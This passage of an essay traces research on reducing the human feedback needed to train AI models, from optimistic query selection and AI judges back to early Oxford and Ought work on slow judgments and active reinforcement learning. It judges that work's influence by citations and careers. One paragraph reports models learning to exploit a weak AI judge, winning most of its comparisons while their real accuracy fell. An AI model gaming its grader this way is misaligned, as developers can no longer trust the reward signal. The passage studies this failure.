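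Whether it is worth using twenty times as much computing to reduce the number of labels also depends on what each label costs. It isn't worth it when another AI model provides labels almost for free, but when each judgment takes an expert two hours, even a modest reduction could justify it.

### Optimism asks the wrong question

A poor selection rule can be far worse than random selection. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), Li and Yan studied optimistic methods, which favour responses that might be very good.

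Suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C. A is worth 1 point and the others are worth nothing, but the program doesn't know this. It measures every answer against A. Since nobody has compared B or C with A, either might be much better, so an optimistic program generates B and C and asks a person to choose between them. The person's choice gives no information about how B or C compares with A, so both remain as uncertain as before and the program asks about them again.

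Li and Yan proved that one published algorithm, VPO, can be stuck like this for a very long time. With a probability of at least 4/(9e), or about 16 percent, it stays at least half a point below the best possible result for

½ × e^(r/β)

rounds. Here r is the largest possible reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The 4/9 is the chance that the first pair, drawn at random, does not include A. If r/β is 20, the program could go on asking useless questions for about 240 million rounds.

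Li and Yan's remedy is to compare each answer from the current model with one from the previous version, which also improves as training continues. A fixed reference model doesn't work if it is poor, because the new answer wins almost every time and the person's choice is again uninformative. They proved that with their method the total loss grows far more slowly, at about the square root of the number of rounds when β is close to zero. Their proof covers a bandit with a fixed set of answers, which is much simpler than a real language model.

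The 2016 paper on active reinforcement learning also found that optimism fails, but in that setting the optimistic agent may never ask for feedback. In Li and Yan's example, the program gets an answer in every round at no extra cost, but the question it asks doesn't help. In both cases, an optimistic program picks actions that might be good, which are not necessarily the ones that would teach it most. Li and Yan's problem is easier to fix, because they could keep the optimism and change only the comparisons.

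Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two decisions in a similar way. Their agent explores with a method much like Thompson sampling. A second procedure then picks the most informative pairs from a batch of attempts, so several people can judge them at once. In their tests, this version performed about as well as one without the selection step and used significantly fewer comparisons.

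### What replaced human labels

The largest savings came from no longer asking people to judge responses. According to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), the turn to AI feedback began in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to decide which of two responses is better. A comparison published in 2023 found that models trained this way were about as well aligned as models trained on human preferences. The 2026 paper's method computes a reward directly from the probabilities that a model assigns to each piece of text, so no model has to output a judgment.

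For mathematics and programming, developers often use verifiable rewards. A program runs tests or compares the model's answer with a known solution, and the result is the reward. This takes little human effort, though somebody still has to supply the tests or solutions, and it is usually more accurate here than a person's impression. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies active learning to this kind of training, so that the program requests correct answers only for selected problems.

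An AI judge is a cheap signal in Evans's sense, and a model can learn to exploit it. Oh and colleagues deliberately included a weak judge in their experiments, and some models trained on its verdicts won more than 90 percent of the comparisons it judged while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10 points. In Ye and Benton's story task, a weak grader with the expert's instructions achieved only 8 percent of the possible improvement. The finding that AI feedback works about as well as human feedback may therefore not carry over to tasks that the judge does badly.

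Many useful tasks have neither an automatic check nor a reliable AI judge. Ye and Benton's examples are alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy. Few people may be able to judge work in such fields well, and models produce it far faster than those people can read it. Ye and Benton expect expert feedback to become more expensive as models improve. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for people to make without help, and suggest combining their method with debate or with explanations that a person can check.

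Even the fine-tuning run that used the least feedback in the story task began with 3,000 expert evaluations and added 1,500 at each update. At two hours per note, the first 3,000 alone would take the pharmacist three years of full-time work.

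## Did the early work influence later research, or only resemble it?

Careful human judgments are still scarce, and many current remedies resemble what FHI and Ought tried between 2016 and 2018. Calling the early work a precursor could mean that it came first, that it dealt with the same problem, that later researchers acknowledged a debt to it, or that some of the same people did both. Only an acknowledged debt is direct evidence of influence, though researchers may cite earlier work merely as a courtesy.

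By that standard, the early work mostly only resembles later research. Christiano influenced the slow-judgment project more than it influenced him. The team that trained agents on human preferences in 2017 knew about active reinforcement learning but built on other methods. The clearest influence is in a much smaller field, the study of rewards that an agent cannot always see.

| Early and later work | Did the early work come first? | Same problem? | Acknowledged debt? | Shared people |
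|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow judgments and amplification | No | Partly | To Christiano, but not from him | Evans and Stuhlmüller, who later wrote about amplification |
| Slow judgments and factored cognition | Yes | Partly | Ought planned to combine them | Evans and Stuhlmüller |
| Active reinforcement learning and efficient RLHF | Before the 2017 paper, but after other active methods | Partly | Citations in 2017 and 2018, but no use of the method | Leike |

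### Who influenced whom on slow judgments

Christiano's February 2016 essay on correcting cheap labels with expensive ones described a person's answers "after increasingly lengthy reflection" as increasingly expensive labels. Kumar's page announcing the Oxford project appeared seven months later. In the project's final report, Evans and colleagues cited Cotra's online summary of amplification, so the idea was already public when the report came out in July 2018, three months before the first amplification paper.

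The team relied heavily on Christiano's work in explaining why the project mattered for AI safety. Their one-paragraph explanation cites eleven works, six of which he wrote or co-wrote. They also thanked him for "valuable conversations".

The acknowledgement went only one way, as Christiano and colleagues cited none of the Oxford work in their 2018 amplification paper. They named Expert Iteration, the kind of training used for AlphaGo Zero, as the method most closely related to their own.

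The omission is most noticeable in the paper's discussion of inverse reinforcement learning, which objects that inferring people's goals on very hard tasks would require a model of human thinking accurate enough to predict what people would want if they had no cognitive limits. Evans and Stuhlmüller had been building simple models of this kind since 2015, yet the passage cites only other researchers. The paper lists just over twenty references, so a missing citation doesn't prove that the Oxford work had no effect on Christiano, who had discussed it with the team. But there is no evidence of such an effect where one would first look for it.

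He also had little to borrow. Evans and colleagues warned that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of predicting slow judgments. The work was also limited, according to the slides titled *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, because the task was to classify statements as true or false, not to train an agent by reinforcement learning. A researcher who wanted to train an agent on careful evaluations would have had to start again with new data.

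The slow-judgment project therefore seems to have applied part of Christiano's programme more than anticipated it, but that reading leaves out two things.

The team seems to have taken its methods from mainstream machine learning and much of its purpose from Christiano. Kumar's page, which is a short progress note and not a full list of influences, doesn't mention Christiano. It lists the closest existing papers as work on "patterns of side information", work on distillation with privileged information, and a "chris rea paper". The last is probably a slip for Christopher Ré, a Stanford computer scientist known for research on weak supervision. Privileged information is extra information that a program has during training but not when it is used. A fast judgment would be privileged information if people supplied it for the training questions but not for new ones. Evans and colleagues still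 listed this field as related in 2018, along with semi-supervised learning and collaborative filtering.

Evans and Stuhlmüller also had their own reason to distrust quick choices. In their first papers under the 2015 grant, they had already argued that what people do is often a poor guide to what they want. Christiano's essays added a way to use more reflective answers in training.

### A change of method inside Ought

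The link between slow judgments and factored cognition is easier to establish, because much of it lies within one small organisation, Ought. Three of the seven people who wrote the 2018 report, Stuhlmüller, Ryan Carey and Andrew Schreiber, listed Ought as their affiliation. Evans later worked there too, and he and Stuhlmüller co-wrote the 2019 proposals for amplification projects and the 2020 report on an experiment in judging arguments one step at a time.

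With so much overlap, lessons from one project almost certainly reached the other, but it is harder to say which ones. The 2018 report's suggestion to record the individual steps people take may have been the beginning of factored cognition, or it may have come from that newer project, since Stuhlmüller had given his talk on factored cognition two months earlier. Ought also expected the newer project to supply data for the older one.

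Researchers outside Ought soon treated the two projects as parts of one approach. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described a method they called imitating expert reasoning, in which a model learns an expert's steps and developers then speed up or improve the result. They cited the slow-judgment report for this idea, together with the amplification paper and a 2018 work by Stuhlmüller, presumably his talk. Their example is a Fermi estimate of the number of pineapples in Denmark. The model would generate questions about the country's population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long shops and homes store them.

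The citation gives the slow-judgment work more credit than it deserves, since the algorithms learned only people's answers, not the steps behind them. The work also had little effect on what Leike and colleagues proposed, because they discussed imitating expert reasoning as an alternative to their own plan, which was to have people evaluate results. They thought that learning experts' reasoning might be less economically competitive.

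Their plan, recursive reward modelling, is more closely related to amplification. Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so the developer first trains simpler agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. With their help, a person can judge the novel and train the writing agent. That agent could then help people evaluate something harder. Leike and colleagues called this an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. They left open whether the helpers' mistakes would accumulate over successive rounds.

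### An idea left to future work

The case for having come first is stronger for active reinforcement learning than for the slow-judgment project. Krueger and his co-authors presented it in December 2016, six months before the preprint on training agents from human preferences appeared. Leike worked on both papers, and the team behind the second thanked Evans for reading a draft.

Christiano, Leike and their co-authors also cited the 2016 paper in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They picked clips on which their reward models disagreed, but would have preferred a value-of-information method, for which they cited the 2016 paper and a 2012 paper by Riad Akrour and colleagues. They left that method to future work.

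They credited other people for the methods they did use. They compared their way of choosing questions to active reward learning, a 2014 method by Christian Daniel and colleagues. They took the basic plan of learning a reward from people's preferences and training an agent on it from Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014. Their way of asking for feedback closely followed a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues, whose program also asked people to compare short stretches of behaviour.

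"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) extended learning from human comparisons to large neural networks. Akrour's team had used simple tasks with hand-written descriptions of what mattered, and asked people to compare whole attempts. The 2017 team asked people to compare short clips instead, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time.

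Training agents on human feedback is older still. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person evaluates an agent's actions as it works, and the agent chooses the action it predicts the person will rate highest. This is demanding for the person, who has to consider the later effects of each action because the agent doesn't. In 2011 Patrick Pilarski and colleagues used human feedback to train the controller of a prosthesis that responds to signals from the user's muscles. The 2017 preference paper and both 2018 papers, on amplification and on reward modelling, cite TAMER. The Oxford researchers also knew of it. Kumar's 2016 page describes another of their projects as combining ordinary rewards with human feedback, "rather than TAMER".

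The 2016 paper had so many predecessors that it cannot have introduced the idea of learning from human feedback, or of choosing which feedback to request. Its model is distinctive because it assigns a cost to each answer, which lets the agent itself decide when another answer is no longer worth requesting. The 2017 team wanted to ask as few questions as possible, but it assigned them no cost, and the researchers decided in advance how quickly the questions would become less frequent.

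Recent work on efficient RLHF has mostly kept to that pattern. When Asghari and colleagues cut the number of comparisons tenfold in 2026, their program chose pairs of responses on which its networks disagreed. This method is much closer to the rule from 2017 than to a calculation of whether an answer is worth its cost. The newest RLHF methods share the Oxford papers' aim of learning more from less feedback, but they pursue it differently.

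The idea reappeared in later work by people who had helped develop it. In their 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues argued that an agent should share responsibility for deciding when it needs feedback, since useful and timely feedback could otherwise be too expensive. They cited both active reinforcement learning papers to support the claim that a reward model could help choose the most informative questions if it estimated its own uncertainty well. However, Leike and Krueger were citing their own earlier work, and the paper listed the idea among several directions that still needed research.

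### Where the debt is clearest

The best evidence of influence outside this group comes from Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) at the University of Alberta, none of whom had worked on the Oxford papers. In *Beyond Optimism*, they credited both Oxford papers with showing why optimistic agents fail when observing a reward lowers their total return, and wrote that they "follow the same line of research".

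In their first paper on monitored MDPs, Parisi and colleagues wrote that active reinforcement learning covers only cases where the agent explicitly chooses whether to ask for feedback and asking always works. Partial monitoring, they wrote, allows many more kinds of feedback but had dealt only with bandits. Monitored MDPs combine the strengths of both.

The Oxford papers are therefore one of two acknowledged predecessors of the Alberta group's work on monitored MDPs, and perhaps not an essential one. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi and colleagues pointed out that Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári had already argued against optimism in partial monitoring, so the Alberta group could have learned of the danger from them. Krueger and his co-authors had also borrowed from partial monitoring. The Oxford papers added tasks in which actions have later effects, as they do in monitored MDPs.

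Bandit researchers made more direct use of the early work. In 2023 Tucker and colleagues compared the 2016 mind-changing heuristic with their own algorithms and repeated one of Schulze and Evans's experiments. This is stronger evidence of influence than a mention in an introduction, because the comparison depended on the Oxford papers.

Citations can become harder to follow as a field grows. Mohammedalamen and Bowling, for example, credited the monitored MDP framework to Parisi's 2024 paper because they were extending it directly. Citation dates can also be confusing. The preference paper cites Krueger's work as a 2016 workshop paper, while Parisi and colleagues date it 2020, which makes it look newer than the RLHF research that cites it.

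### Where the people went

Ideas can also spread when researchers change jobs. Evans keeps a list of former collaborators and of people he has mentored, with their current positions. Around September 2025 it gave the following for the people most involved in the early work:

| Person | Early work | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Active reinforcement learning | Anthropic |
| David Krueger | Active reinforcement learning, plans for the slow-judgment project | Assistant professor at Mila in Montreal, formerly at Cambridge |
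| Andreas Stuhlmüller | Slow judgments, factored cognition | Elicit |
| Zac Kenton | Slow judgments | Google DeepMind |
| Tom McGrath | Slow judgments | Co-founder of Goodfire, formerly at Google DeepMind |
| Ryan Carey | Slow judgments | Optiver, a trading firm |
| Girish Sastry | Early work on slow judgments, "Trial without Error" | Independent researcher, formerly at OpenAI |
| William Saunders | "Trial without Error", factored cognition | Anthropic, formerly at OpenAI |

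Five of these eight had jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind at some point, and Krueger was an intern at DeepMind when he worked on the reward-modelling paper. People from the early projects were therefore unusually well placed to bring the projects' ideas to the companies that later trained large models, but their employment doesn't show that they did.

Kenton's case shows how hard it is to tell influence from resemblance. In 2024 he published a study of how well weak AI judges can oversee stronger models, which is close to the question that motivated the slow-judgment project. But research on debate had raised the same question independently, so he could have changed subject without the earlier project. Saunders has a more continuous record. He worked on human intervention in 2017, amplification in 2019 and the evaluation of arguments in 2020, and later joined Anthropic's alignment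 science team.

Evans moved on to other subjects. He directs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, and studies deception in language models and how training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave more widely. None of the early papers is among the highlights on his home page, although those go back only to 2021. He remained on Ought's board.

The early work may have had more effect through the people it trained than through its results. Evans lists at least ten people he mentored between 2016 and 2018, and most of them stayed in AI research. But not all of these careers can be credited to the projects, because the people who joined were already interested in the subject. Krueger, for instance, was a machine learning researcher in Montreal before he began collaborating with FHI.
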